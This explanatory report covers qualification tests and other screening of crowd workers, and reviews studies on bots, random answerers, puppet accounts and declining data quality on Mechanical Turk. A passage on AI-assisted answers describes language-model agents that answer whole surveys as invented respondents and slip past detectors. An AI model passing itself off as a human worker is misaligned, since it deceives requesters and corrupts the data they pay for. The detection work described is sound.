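# Qualification tests for crowd workers: screening out bots and random answerers before an annotation task

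## What a qualification test is and whom it is meant to stop

A qualification test is a short graded exam that people must pass before they can take a paid job on a crowdsourcing platform, a website where companies and researchers offer thousands of small tasks to strangers. In many of these tasks, people label data, for example by marking a comment as abusive or choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The buyer never meets the workers, some of whom click at random, run scripts or operate several accounts. The test is meant to keep those workers out of the paid job.

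The requester is the person or organisation that posts a task and pays for it. A worker is a person, or an account presented as a person, that does the task. The definition includes such accounts because the requester sees only the account.

Suppose a requester wants to know which of 10,000 comments are abusive. It posts the comments as small tasks and sets a price for each, often a few cents. Workers choose tasks from the list and submit answers. The requester then approves or rejects each piece of work and pays only for what it approves. It uses the labels to train an AI model, or to evaluate one by comparing the model's output with the human answers.

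Refusing to pay for junk answers is not enough protection, because the requester has to know which answers are junk, and a requester who already knew the right answers would not be buying labels. Careless rejection also hurts honest workers. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), a former worker's account, lists mass rejections of completed work among the problems that workers faced. So it makes sense to sort workers before the main task, the paid labelling, begins.

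Most of the evidence on how to screen crowd workers comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026) give 30 September 2026 as the date it closed permanently. The closure also removed Mechanical Turk workers from two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, which companies had used to order labels and human reviews. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* reports that Amazon named no official replacement.

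Requesters now choose between two different kinds of supplier. General crowd platforms such as Prolific still offer lower-paid tasks, mostly surveys, social science studies and judgements used to tune AI models to human preferences. Specialist companies such as Mercor and Scale AI recruit people to train models, and some of that work requires professional expertise. A task on Mechanical Turk typically paid a few cents. In July 2026, Mercor was offering $80 to $120 an hour for "finance evaluators" and "journalism evaluators", according to *AI and the new Mechanical Turk* (2026), a column in The Straits Times.

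### What random answers do to a measurement

If 30% of a set of yes/no labels are coin flips and the rest are correct, 15% of all the labels are wrong, because half the coin flips are right by luck.

A model that classifies 90% of the comments correctly scores only 78% when graded against those labels, 85% of which are correct. The model agrees with a label when both are right (0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765) or when both are wrong, since a yes/no question has only one wrong answer (0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015). A weaker model that classifies 80% correctly scores 71%. The label errors lower both scores and shrink the gap between the models from ten points to seven.

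Random answers distort estimates of rare categories more. Suppose 10% of comments are abusive, and 30% of the labels are random yes-or-no guesses while the rest are correct. The share of comments labeled abusive will be about 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%, more than double the true rate.

The standard remedy is to buy three labels for each comment, at three times the price, and take the majority. If each label independently has a 15% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. But if one person operates two of the three accounts, the errors are no longer independent, and that person decides the label alone.

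### Who turns up

A requester may meet at least seven kinds of participant, and a test of knowledge works very unevenly against them.

| Participant | What happens | Can a test of knowledge stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random answerer | A person answers without reading the question | Yes, apart from lucky guesses |
| Bot | A program submits answers without a person choosing them | Yes if it guesses, no if it has the right answers |
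| Holder of puppet accounts | One person operates several accounts | No, if that person knows the material |
| Worker hiding a true location | A person connects through a server in another country to look eligible | Only if the person lacks some local knowledge or language |
| Worker giving AI-assisted answers | A person gets answers wholly or partly from a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT | Only if the model gets the questions wrong |
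| AI agent | A language-model system operates the browser and completes the task by itself | Only if the model gets the questions wrong |
| Honest worker who misunderstands the task | A person reads carefully and applies the wrong rule | Yes, though this may turn away someone worth keeping |

The pattern occurs because an exam score shows whether the answers were right but gives no direct information about who or what produced them.

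Random answerers are the easy ones to screen out. *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020) describes qualification tests for workers who would label photographs from cattle farms. The simpler test showed ten images and asked whether a balloon-like object (part of the birth membranes) was visible behind the cow. The right answer was "yes" for five images and "no" for the other five. Workers who got at least eight right, the pass mark, were invited to the main task. Someone flipping a coin would reach that score about once in 18 attempts.

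Some workers who cheat put in more effort than others. For *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) surveyed 1,000 workers on the CrowdFlower platform and had experts sort the faulty responses. "Fast deceivers" typed gibberish such as "adasd" or pasted the survey's title into unrelated boxes. "Smart deceivers" gave meaningless answers that fit the required format, such as "one, two, three" when asked for keywords describing their favourite tasks. Some took special care over questions that looked like checks. Such workers may well pass a qualification test and then stop trying once the paid work starts.

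The word "bot" can be confusing. *Automated Bot Detection Using Bayesian Latent Class Models in Online Surveys* applies it both to malicious software and to "click farms", where people fill in surveys indiscriminately, but the two need different defences. In the summer of 2018, for example, researchers noticed a burst of poor answers on Mechanical Turk, many from the same few locations, and some suspected bots. TurkPrime, which made tools for researchers using the platform, traced about 60 of the repeated locations to server farms. It then surveyed 140 respondents from those locations and 100 from elsewhere. According to the Association for Psychological Science's report *These Aren’t the Bots You’re Looking For*, both groups passed the tasks designed to catch bots. The server-farm group did worse on an English screener and on questions about culture, and TurkPrime concluded that these were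 people with limited English.

A language test was a reasonable way to screen out workers from outside the required country, but a bot check was not. Amazon's own country filter was weak because, according to its *QualificationRequirement* documentation, it used the location workers stated when they opened their accounts. However, someone abroad with excellent English will pass a language test. How much this matters depends on the job. It would spoil a survey of American political opinion but would probably not harm a task such as counting cows.

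Puppet accounts are even harder to screen out, because one competent person can pass the same test under five names. Catching them takes evidence from outside the test, such as the internet address behind each account. *Perceptions and Interest in Healthy Longevity Medicine Among Adults in Nigeria* used Google Forms, had no such addresses, and acknowledges that one person could have answered several times under different email addresses without being noticed. But different people can also share an internet address, and Kauffman describes security rules on Mechanical Turk that could ban members of one family for sharing a home connection.

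If a language model can answer the test questions, a worker who pastes them into a chatbot will pass, perhaps more reliably than an honest worker who makes slips. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) addresses workers who use chatbots to complete open-ended questions with minimal effort. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) studied AI use ranging from generated or revised answers to agents that answer an entire survey as one invented respondent. The performance of existing detectors of machine-written text fell towards chance on those agents' answers. Prolific has experimented with questions that a person should not be able to answer but an AI agent probably could, so that a right answer counts against the worker.

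Papers differ on whether to use a test to stop honest workers who misunderstand the task. *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (2024) asked workers to estimate how long a statement stays true. Many answers in its pilot runs made no sense under any reading, which the paper attributes to a mixture of spam, dishonesty and "a complete lack of task understanding", so it introduced a test for each of its tasks. *POQue* (2022), a dataset about everyday events, instead gave workers feedback and kept those who improved. The paper accepts that a test can filter out spam, but raises the concern that it could also exclude capable people over an early misunderstanding.

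Both choices are defensible, because every test admits some bad workers (false admissions) and turns away some good ones (false rejections). False rejections are much harder to notice, since the requester never sees the labels those workers would have produced.

### From filter to main task

Requesters usually combine several defences, starting with the cheapest. *CrowdSpeech and VoxDIY* (2021), which collected transcripts of speech recordings, used almost all of them in that order.

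The screening began with a platform filter, an admission rule based on what the platform already records about a worker. Only workers who said they knew English could see the English recordings, and likewise for Russian. Every eligible worker then took an exam, which was to transcribe ten recordings. The researchers scored the transcripts by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. They admitted anyone who scored 40% or lower. This pass mark is generous, and presumably few people who were really listening failed. The researchers paid everyone who took the exam, including those who failed.

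On Mechanical Turk, a requester could limit the main task to workers who had passed the test by giving them a custom qualification, a mark that the main task required. Amazon's *Create a qualification requirement that workers have achieved at least 80% accuracy* describes the steps. The requester posts some tasks with known answers, scores each worker and records the score, say 93, against the worker's account. The requester then posts the main task with a minimum score of 80, and the platform blocks everyone else. Requesters can also restrict access by hand, as Morinaga and colleagues did with their invitation links.

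Screening can be very selective. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (2023), which used crowd workers to judge language model outputs, accepted 29 of 1,000 applicants. The researchers combined platform filters with a ten-item screening test, looked for more than 85% agreement with their in-house annotators, and read the reasons workers gave for their choices.

Checks should continue after admission, because a pass shows only what someone could do on the day of the exam. The transcription project used rules throughout the main task to catch spammers and workers who were consistently wrong. In the project on how long statements stay true, the researchers read the first 20 submissions from each worker. The task that involved writing new text still brought in poor work, which they had to remove or correct by hand. They suggested replacing the exam in future with a trial task that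 lets the requester give feedback before deciding whom to admit.

### Terms that overlap

A gold question is a question whose correct answer the requester already knows. Requesters often build qualification tests from gold questions, which workers answer before the main task, knowing that they are being tested. Requesters also mix gold questions with ordinary ones inside the main task, hoping that workers can't tell them apart. These hidden questions can catch workers who pass the test and then stop trying. However, *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) notes that if a large batch contains only a few gold questions, workers can identify them together and warn each other.

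An attention check is an easy question that anyone who reads it should get right. It tests only whether the worker is reading, whereas a good qualification test also covers the labelling rules. Attention checks come from survey research, where many questions have no correct answer.

The literature does not distinguish attention checks from gold-standard questions. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (2016) asked workers whether descriptions matched images, and placed three questions with known answers among every 58. One paired the words "A very tall sailboat" with a picture of a woman in a white dress. The paper calls these questions attention checks and defines them as gold-standard questions, and both terms fit.

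The phrase "in-platform qualification" has had two meanings. It can refer to the ready-made filters that a platform supplies, or to a requester's own exam, hosted by the platform's test feature. On Mechanical Turk, the ready-made filters included a worker's approval rate, number of approved tasks and country, along with "Masters" status, which Amazon gave to workers it considered elite. For a custom exam, the requester uploaded questions with an answer key, and the platform marked the answers and granted the qualification automatically. But this feature worked only through programming tools and the command line, according to Amazon's *Managing qualification types*. A requester who used the ordinary website had to put the questions somewhere else, for instance in a normal paid task, then mark the answers and assign the qualification separately.

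## How common random answerers, bots and duplicate accounts have been

Published estimates of the share of bad participants on crowd platforms vary widely. One survey on Mechanical Turk produced about 2% unusable responses in 2013 and about 89% when the same team repeated it in 2022. Part of the variation arises because answers on Mechanical Turk got much worse, and part because researchers have counted very different things as "bad". Nearly all the evidence comes from surveys, mostly on Mechanical Turk, and little of it measures participants' use of language models.

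### The bot alarm of 2018

In August 2018 Max Hui Bai, a graduate student at the University of Minnesota, asked a Facebook group for psychologists whether anyone else's Mechanical Turk data had got worse. The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research about everything* (2018) describes many replies from around the world reporting inconsistent answers, nonsense in the text boxes and odd results from well-established experiments. Bai also reported that the same locations appeared repeatedly in the data, which led some researchers to suspect bots. Survey software estimates these locations from a participant's internet address.

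Panos Ipeirotis, a New York University professor who studies crowd work, was calmer. He told Wired that most people already knew how to deal with noise from bots and inattentive workers (NYU Stern, *Professor Panos Ipeirotis discusses concerns that bots are negatively impacting the survey*, 2018).

*Data contamination on MTurk* (Ryan, 2018) examines 1,097 responses to an experiment on political advertising that Ryan and a colleague ran in July 2018. Almost 70 of the responses came from one location in Buffalo, New York. Of those, 47 gave an age of 30, and 46 of the 47 gave their sex as male. The experiment was about an invented candidate called Mike Harper, and participants saw different versions of the materials. One Buffalo response mentioned that Harper had resigned from his job, a detail that appeared only in a version that account never received. Ryan took this as proof that one person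 or program controlled several accounts, though two workers comparing notes could have produced the same response.

Ryan also found identical text in surveys that were open at the same time, and concluded that a person was working with the help of software. He put the fraudulent share at 9.38% at least, since similar answers also came from other places, including Las Vegas. He could not drop every repeated location because many honest people shared one too. TurkPrime, the toolmaker that later became CloudResearch, had estimated a fraudulent share of 2.5% or less for most samples.

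CloudResearch then ran its own investigation, which compared about 140 workers from server farms with 100 others. To find the first group, Moss and Litman searched the company's records for workers who had submitted more than 80% of their tasks through known server farms. They found 560 and invited them to a survey (*After the Bot Scare*).

Both groups passed two bot checks, reCAPTCHA (Google's test for telling people from programs) and a "honeypot" (an extra answer box that a person can't see but a simple program would fill in). The server-farm workers took nearly twice as long as the comparison group, which would be odd for a program built to earn money quickly. More than half of them answered a personality questionnaire about as inconsistently as someone answering at random. Shown a picture of an eggplant, 89% of them called it a "brinjal", the usual word in Indian English, while 95% of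 the comparison group called it an eggplant. Moss and Litman inferred that the server-farm workers were probably in India.

CloudResearch sells screening tools, and the article recommends the company's own blocking features as the solution, which is a reason for some caution. The evidence that people were involved is fairly good but not conclusive. In *Mechanical Turk*, a 2021 essay, Gureckis describes how a worker could solve the reCAPTCHA by hand and then start a script to do the rest. Moss and Litman also chose their first group of workers because they used server farms, so the results describe those workers but don't show how common they were.

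*The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis* (Kennedy, Clifford and colleagues, 2020) is a better source. Kennedy and colleagues checked the internet addresses of nearly 25,000 people who had taken their surveys since 2013. All the surveys required workers to be in the United States and have an approval rate of at least 95%. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents were either abroad or hiding their location. The share had already passed 15% in April 2015, so the problem began at least three years before people raised the alarm. Among the foreign respondents who had not hidden their location, the largest group (about 18%) was in Venezuela, followed by India at about 12%. Kennedy and colleagues also describe TurkPrime's eggplant test, but they put the "brinjal" share at a little over half, which casts some doubt on the 89% figure.

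They found very few bots. In a survey of about 600 people on 22 August 2018, at the height of the alarm, six answered the quality questions and then stopped at the reCAPTCHA. Even if all six were bots, they made up only about 1% of the sample. The timing of the responses and the mix of internet providers also suggested that many different people were masking their locations, rather than a few people using many accounts. This fits poorly with Ryan's account, but the samples were different and both patterns could have existed.

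### What bad workers did on CrowdFlower

Three years before the alarm, Gadiraju and colleagues had classified bad workers by their answers rather than their identities. They paid 1,000 CrowdFlower workers $0.20 each to take a survey in English, and deliberately left some of the platform's quality controls off to see how the crowd normally behaved.

The survey contained two easy attention checks, and 432 workers failed at least one of them. Of the 568 who passed both, only 335 gave perfect responses. Five experts read the answers of the other 233 and of the 432 who had failed a check, and sorted these 665 workers into types, placing some under two.

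More than 70% of the 665 workers were either fast deceivers, who typed gibberish, or "rule breakers", who answered the question but ignored part of the instructions, for example by giving too few keywords. Smart deceivers, who disguised their meaningless answers, made up about 13%. About 6% were "gold standard preys", who gave acceptable answers but failed a check. About 2.5% were ineligible, such as those who wrote that this was their first task when the instructions required five earlier ones.

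The checks caught some of these types much better than others. Nearly 60% of the 432 workers who failed a check were fast deceivers, who weren't trying at all. Among the 233 who passed but still gave faulty answers, about 65% were rule breakers and over 20% were smart deceivers. If Gadiraju and colleagues had removed only the workers who failed, about four in ten of those left would still have given some faulty answers.

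Nearly half of the 665 bad workers gave an unacceptable answer to the first open-ended question. Of the rest, over 30% first did so on the second such question, but another 30% didn't until the fourth, so a very short test would have missed them.

The paper calls much of this behaviour "malicious", though it acknowledges that nobody can tell a worker's intentions from an answer. A worker who breaks the rules may have misread the instructions.

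### The decline of Mechanical Turk

The most striking figures come from a team that ran essentially the same survey four times. Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues (2023), in *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, asked workers about social media and about who should control personal data. Each time they admitted only workers in the United States with a 95% approval rate. The share of responses that they had to discard rose as follows:

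| Survey | Share discarded | Number discarded |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | 2.4% | 6 of 250 |
| April 2018 | 5.2% | 26 of 500 |
| February 2019 | 12.4% | 62 of 500 |
| June 2022 | 88.8% | 222 of 250 |

The points system gave a response points for wrong answers to two reading questions, skipped questions, nonsense in the text boxes and finishing in under six and a half minutes. It allowed two errors. Some of the marking is a matter of judgement, but two people marked the 250 responses from 2022 separately and agreed on 241 before discussing the rest.

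Marshall and colleagues blame the collapse mainly on poor English rather than bad faith. One question asked people to describe the last time they had removed something from a social network, and almost 10% of the 2022 workers answered with a time or date, such as "11:00 PM". Another asked for the name of the company where two characters, Greg and Homer, worked. The correct answer was Xiblix, an invented company mentioned four times in the survey, but at least 17 workers gave answers connected with *The Simpsons*. They had apparently typed the question into a search engine, which takes more effort than a merely lazy worker would be likely to make.

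Poor English also damaged the answers to questions that only required a click. The survey contained 25 statements that workers rated on a seven-point scale. In 2013 the average ratings of the most and least popular statements were 4.23 points apart. In the raw 2022 data the gap was 0.65, because workers mildly agreed with everything. The reading questions no longer separated good work from bad very well. Of the 28 acceptable responses, 26 had both answers right, but so had over a quarter of the discarded responses.

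Similar answers also suggest that some accounts were connected. Five of the 2022 accounts completed "Susie is looking for a job as a" with "women", although the right answer was "journalist" and the word "women" did not appear in the survey. Another six gave variants of "health care" as Greg and Homer's employer, and most of these six copied passages from Facebook's help pages into a later answer. Marshall and colleagues could not tell whether one person was operating several accounts or several people were working together.

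The 88.8% figure may be unrepresentative because it comes from a single batch of 250 surveys, which workers finished in about two hours on a Monday afternoon. A few organised groups could account for a large part of a batch that small. The rise from 2.4% to 12.4% between 2013 and 2019 is smaller but is based on more responses.

Other studies also found that data quality on Mechanical Turk was poor by then. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same survey to about 500 adults on each of several platforms. High-quality respondents made up 67.94% of the sample on Prolific, 61.98% on CloudResearch and 26.40% on Mechanical Turk. The figure was 53.22% on Qualtrics, which finds participants through other companies, and 52.79% in a pool of university students.

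The CloudResearch participants were also Mechanical Turk workers, but the researchers recruited them through CloudResearch's filters. The gap between 26.40% and 61.98% is therefore mostly a difference between screened and unscreened workers on the same platform.

No platform funded this comparison, which matters because companies in this market publish studies that favour themselves. According to Douglas and colleagues, researchers connected with Prolific had earlier ranked it first for data quality, and CloudResearch's team replied that those researchers had switched off many of CloudResearch's filters. The Prolific group then added a second study with the filters on.

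The Douglas study counted respondents as high-quality only if they passed at least four of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, and left the final comment box blank or wrote something meaningful in it. They also needed a unique account, IP address and location, and must not have ticked a box admitting that the data were poor.

Between 89% and 99% of the Mechanical Turk workers passed each of four attention checks, and 76% passed a fifth, which asked them to recall a colour from the consent form. Two other criteria accounted for most of the exclusions. Only 53.4% of workers had a unique location, and only 54.4% did not tick the box. If those two criteria were independent, they alone would cut the sample to about 29% (0.534 × 0.544), close to the final 26.4%.

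Both criteria are debatable. Location estimates are so rough that two honest people in the same city can appear at the same coordinates, and a worker who admits being distracted is at least honest about it. Still, about 90% of Prolific users had a unique location in a sample of the same size, so rough coordinates can't explain the whole gap. Mechanical Turk workers also did worse on other measures. After watching a short video about sustainability, 52% of them could pick out its description, compared with 83% of Prolific users.

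Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, used a simpler method. He gave workers 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should disagree with the other, so the two answers should be negatively correlated across a sample. In 2024 he tested 100 people from Prolific, 100 from Connect (a newer CloudResearch service) and two groups from Mechanical Turk: 400 workers with no entry filter beyond living in the United States, and 600 with over 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%.

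On Prolific, 23 of the 27 pairs had a clear negative correlation, and on Connect, 21 did. In both Mechanical Turk groups, 26 of the 27 had a clear positive correlation. For example, Mechanical Turk workers who said they talked a lot were also more likely to say they rarely talked.

Random clicking can't produce this positive correlation, because random answers to two questions are unrelated and only pull the correlation towards zero. A positive correlation appears when workers repeat the same answer. If one worker chooses "agree" for every question and another always chooses "disagree", each gives matching answers to both questions in every pair.

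The usual checks helped only partly. Kay removed anyone who answered too quickly, gave the same response to over half the items in a row, or failed at least two of four attention checks. This removed 47% of the unfiltered group, but 18 pairs were still positively correlated. In the filtered group, it removed 61% of the workers, and seven pairs were still positively correlated.

Kay's headline figure of 96% is a share of statement pairs, not of careless workers. A footnote gives the share of individuals whose own answers to the pairs were positively correlated when they should have been negatively correlated. It was 47.56% in the unfiltered Mechanical Turk group, 42.68% in the filtered one, 1.01% on Connect and 0% on Prolific. With samples of only 100, the true shares on Connect and Prolific could easily be a few per cent.

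Kay also asked participants whether they were a large language model. In the unfiltered group, 37% said yes and another 27% answered "English". The answer "English", at least, looks like the kind of misunderstanding that Marshall and colleagues described.

### One person, many accounts

Wang, Jui and Thorpe (2025), in *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?*, give the clearest evidence on puppet accounts. In 2022 they ran two studies of login systems on Mechanical Turk to learn how people create and remember passwords. Both were open to workers in the United States with at least 500 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate. The researchers happened to notice that many supposedly separate people had the same passwords.

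In the first study, 558 accounts each created a password. Some repetition is normal, since a lot of people choose something like "123456". So the researchers looked up each repeated password in a public collection of leaked passwords, which covers about 5.6 billion uses, to see how common it was. If a password makes up a fraction *p* of the collection, the chance that at least *k* of *n* independent people choose it is

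P(X ≥ k) = 1 − Σ C(n, x) pˣ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ, summing over x from 0 to k − 1.

When that chance was tiny, they concluded that one person controlled all the accounts with that password. In the most extreme case, 57 accounts used a password that makes up about four in every billion leaked passwords. The odds that even one of 558 independent people would choose it are about two in a million.

The researchers found 31 such "puppeteers", with between 2 and 57 accounts each. The paper gives the total share of puppets as 33% in the abstract, 35.1% in the text and 34.6% in a table. The table's figure is the best one to use because it matches the count of 193 accounts out of 558. Another 127 accounts (22.7%) failed an attention check, leaving 238 that the researchers considered valid.

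This method assumes that Mechanical Turk workers choose passwords much as the general public does, which may not be true. For example, a password based on the platform's name could be rare in the leaked collection but popular among the platform's workers. That could explain some of the small groups, but it would be hard to explain 57 accounts that way.

The second study instead detected shared control through PINs. The system gave each of 698 accounts a random four-digit PIN and stored it in the participant's browser, so that anyone who closed the window by mistake would get the same PIN on returning. Someone who came back in the same browser under a different account would also see the old PIN, if both accounts were in the same one of the four experimental groups. Wang and colleagues classed every account that shared a PIN within its group as a puppet.

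By that rule, 384 accounts (55%) were puppets, operated by at least 38 people, according to the table. The text gives 394 accounts and 56.5%, and the abstract gives 56.4%. The table also has small errors (its puppets and valid workers add up to 701 rather than 698), so "about 55%" is as precise as the figures allow.

Some PINs will match by chance. A group of 181 people contains 16,290 possible pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, so about 1.6 pairs should match by accident. Across all four groups, that is about six pairs, or a dozen accounts, which is a small correction to 384. The paper gives a far lower probability, 0.00016, because it calculates the chance that two people in a group of 181 both receive one particular PIN, such as 4831, rather than the chance of a match on any PIN.

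Some pairs of accounts that shared a browser could belong to two people in one household who use the same computer, but that would hardly explain the sets of up to eight accounts that the researchers found. The method also misses many duplicates. It would catch a person with two accounts only if both ended up in the same group, which happens about one time in four, and anyone could evade it by clearing the browser's storage.

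Wang and colleagues concluded that people rather than programs were behind most of the accounts. Their evidence came from the first study, which recorded mouse, keyboard and scrolling activity. A program replaying a recorded session should scroll the same way and give the same answers each time. A simple program might also skip the optional search box or always choose the first item offered. Only one of the 31 puppeteers showed more than one of these signs, and only one gave identical multiple-choice answers from every account. The few who returned for a second session had forgotten their passwords and made small mistakes with capital letters and digits when they tried to log in.

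The researchers claim only a lack of conclusive evidence for bots. They accept that puppeteers may automate parts of a task, and Gureckis points out that a script that added random variation to its clicks would be hard to tell from a bored human. But forgetting a password suggests that a human is operating the account.

One way a person could obtain 57 accounts on a platform that required American tax details was to buy or rent them. In April 2024, Wang and colleagues found Facebook groups advertising Mechanical Turk accounts, some of which already had thousands of approved tasks.

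Puppets can change a study's result. In a password experiment by the same team, a new method appeared to produce stronger passwords after the researchers removed the puppets (p = 0.002, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about twice in a thousand trials if the method did nothing). With the puppets included, there was no clear difference (p = 0.466). However, this comparison may overstate the benefit of screening. If the researchers identified puppets by their repeated passwords, as in the first study, they removed people based on what they were trying to measure.

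### Why the figures cannot be averaged

The table shows why averaging these results would give a nearly meaningless number.

| Study | Platform and date | Entry filter | Sample | What counted as bad | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gadiraju and colleagues | CrowdFlower, published 2015 | English-language task | 1,000 | Failed at least one of two attention checks | 43.2% |
| Ryan | Mechanical Turk, July 2018 | No repeat participants | 1,097 | Suspicious location or tell-tale answers | At least 9.38% |
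| Kennedy and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, August 2018 | US, 100 tasks, over 95% approval | 576 | Foreign or hidden location | 16.7% |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Same survey | Same | 576 | Failed any of five quality checks | 6.8% |
| Marshall and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, June 2022 | US, 95% approval | 250 | Too many errors on a points system | 88.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, 2022 | US, 500 tasks, 95% approval | 558 | Shared an unlikely password | 34.6% |
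| Wang and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, 2022 | Same | 698 | Shared a PIN, and so a browser | 55% |
| Douglas and colleagues | Mechanical Turk, published 2023 | US, 100 surveys, 95% approval | 500 | Missed any part of a combined standard | 73.6% |
| Douglas and colleagues | Prolific, published 2023 | Same | 496 | Same | 32.1% |
| Kay | Mechanical Turk, November 2024 | US, over 500 tasks, over 95% approval | 600 | Gave similar answers to opposite statements | 42.7% |
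| Kay | Prolific, July 2024 | US | 100 | Same | 0% |

Almost all Prolific users passed the check in Kay's study, while about a third fell short in the study by Douglas and colleagues. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different criteria. Kay counted people who contradicted themselves across a whole questionnaire, while Douglas and colleagues also excluded anyone who finished in under three minutes or admitted to being distracted.

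Even within a single sample, the share of bad respondents depends on how they are defined. In the August 2018 survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 96 of the 576 respondents had a foreign or hidden location and 39 failed a quality check. The reported percentages imply that only 25 people were in both groups. The bad share was therefore 4.3% counting only people in both groups, or 19.1% counting everyone in either. Most respondents with a foreign or hidden location passed the quality check.

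Gureckis reports a similar spread from his own laboratory. In one Mechanical Turk study, about 16% of 300 participants took unusually many attempts to pass a comprehension quiz. In another, nearly 40% failed simple questions about how physical objects behave. The two studies used different checks, and their participants may also have differed.

Some of these problems matter less for labelling than for surveys. A false location may not matter when workers draw boxes around objects in images, since Marshall and colleagues note that this only requires them to understand the directions. But puppet accounts still undermine majority voting. Gadiraju and colleagues say that the mix of bad workers depends on the type of task, and they chose surveys partly because cheating there is hard to detect.

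A survey normally takes one response from each account, so the share of bad accounts is also the share of bad responses. In a labelling task, one account can label thousands of items. If 30% of the accounts are bad and each labels four times as many items as an honest one, the bad accounts supply about 63% of the labels.

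## Platform filters or a test of one's own

A requester can screen out bad accounts by filtering workers by their platform records, testing them on the task itself, or both. A filter takes a few clicks to set up, while a test takes longer to prepare but measures whether a worker can do the task. By 2024, the most popular filter on Mechanical Turk, an approval rate of at least 95%, had become almost useless on its own, though some stricter filters still worked.

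### Where the records came from

Mechanical Turk calculated a worker's approval rate by dividing the number of approved tasks by the total approved or rejected, according to TurkerView's *Introduction to mTurk Qualifications*, a guide for workers. Amazon separately recorded tasks that a worker opened and then gave up, so someone who gave up half the tasks they opened could still have a perfect approval rate.

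The number of approved tasks was a running total. Tagging one picture added as much to it as transcribing a long recording.

Amazon awarded Master status by its own internal criteria. According to Amazon's description, reproduced in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* (Shimoni and Axelrod, 2025), software identified workers who performed well across many kinds of task and kept monitoring them. Masters who failed this monitoring could lose their status.

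CloudResearch, a company outside the platform, vetted about 165,000 workers and sorted them into an "Approved Group" of roughly 100,000 and a "Blocked Group" of roughly 65,000. It used three sources of information, according to Hauser, Moss and colleagues (2022) in *Evaluating CloudResearch’s Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality*. CloudResearch looked for workers whom several researchers had put on their private exclusion lists. It also gave workers its own surveys, which were full of quality checks. Finally, it looked for technical warning signs, such as one device attempting a survey twice or software that filled in answers automatically.

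An exclusion did not count as a rejection, so a worker whom several researchers had excluded could keep a spotless approval rate.

### Why approval rates drifted upward

*TurkPrime.com*, a paper describing the TurkPrime software, explains that when a requester rejected work on Mechanical Turk, the worker lost the payment and the rejection stayed on their permanent record. Many university ethics boards did not let researchers withhold payment. Judging the work also took time, and requesters who rejected too much of it risked punishing workers who had tried.

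Most academics approved nearly every submission. Hauser and colleagues report that 49% of the researchers using CloudResearch had never rejected a submission, and another 38% had rejected less than 1%. Across 40 million submissions, the rejection rate was 0.5%. They contrast this with a typical estimate that 8% to 12% of survey responses are poor.

An approval-rate filter works badly when requesters reject very little work. Suppose 10% of submissions are poor, 0.5% of all submissions are rejected, and every rejected submission is poor. A poor submission then has a 5% chance of rejection, so a worker who submits only junk will average a 95% approval rate, which is the usual threshold. A worker who submits junk half the time will average 97.5%. These figures come from academic studies, and commercial requesters may have been stricter, but a 95% filter could still admit some very bad workers.

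The platform also treated a worker's approval rate as 100% until the worker had done 100 tasks. A requester who set a minimum approval rate without a minimum number of tasks therefore admitted every new account.

Approval rates could also fall for reasons unrelated to a worker's ability. *A Survey of NLP-Related Crowdsourcing HITs* (Huynh, Bigham and Eskenazi, 2021) describes requesters who rejected whole batches when the results disappointed them, which lowered the scores of good and bad workers alike. If a worker with 1,000 approved tasks and no rejections had a batch of 60 rejected, their rate would fall to 94.3%, and they would need another 140 approvals in a row to get back to 95%. A worker with 10,000 approved tasks would still have a rate of 99.4% after the same loss.

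### The rise and fall of the 95% filter

Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti made the best-known case for the approval-rate filter in 2014. In their first experiment, 458 workers with approval rates above 95% and 236 with lower rates took a personality survey. Among those who received attention checks, 2.6% of the high-rated workers failed one, compared with 33.9% of the low-rated workers. The high-rated workers also answered related questions more consistently. Attention checks did not measurably improve the high-rated workers' data, so the researchers concluded that a good reputation was enough to ensure good data.

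In the second experiment, the researchers again tried to recruit low-rated workers, this time with approval rates below 90%. They got only 30 responses in ten days, even after raising the pay from 70 cents to a dollar, while 537 high-rated workers responded in under two days. They thought the more likely explanation was that the system had driven bad workers away, but they also considered that requesters might be approving too much work, so that bad workers had high ratings too.

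Later evidence favours the second, though the earlier guess was reasonable at the time. Shimoni and Axelrod ran the most direct test in 2024, comparing workers recruited with no requirements, workers with an approval rate of at least 95%, and Masters. The main experiment had 305, 296 and 59 people in these groups, and a replication with a different questionnaire had 297, 272 and 53.

Shimoni and Axelrod had each participant answer a set of questions twice, in the original wording and in a close paraphrase. For example, "I often think about my mobile phone when I am not using it" was paraphrased as a statement about pondering the phone when it wasn't in one's hands. They then calculated the correlation between each person's two sets of answers, which should be high for people who read the questions and near zero for those who click at random.

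With no requirements, the average correlation was 0.11. The 95% filter raised it slightly, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Masters averaged about 0.7.

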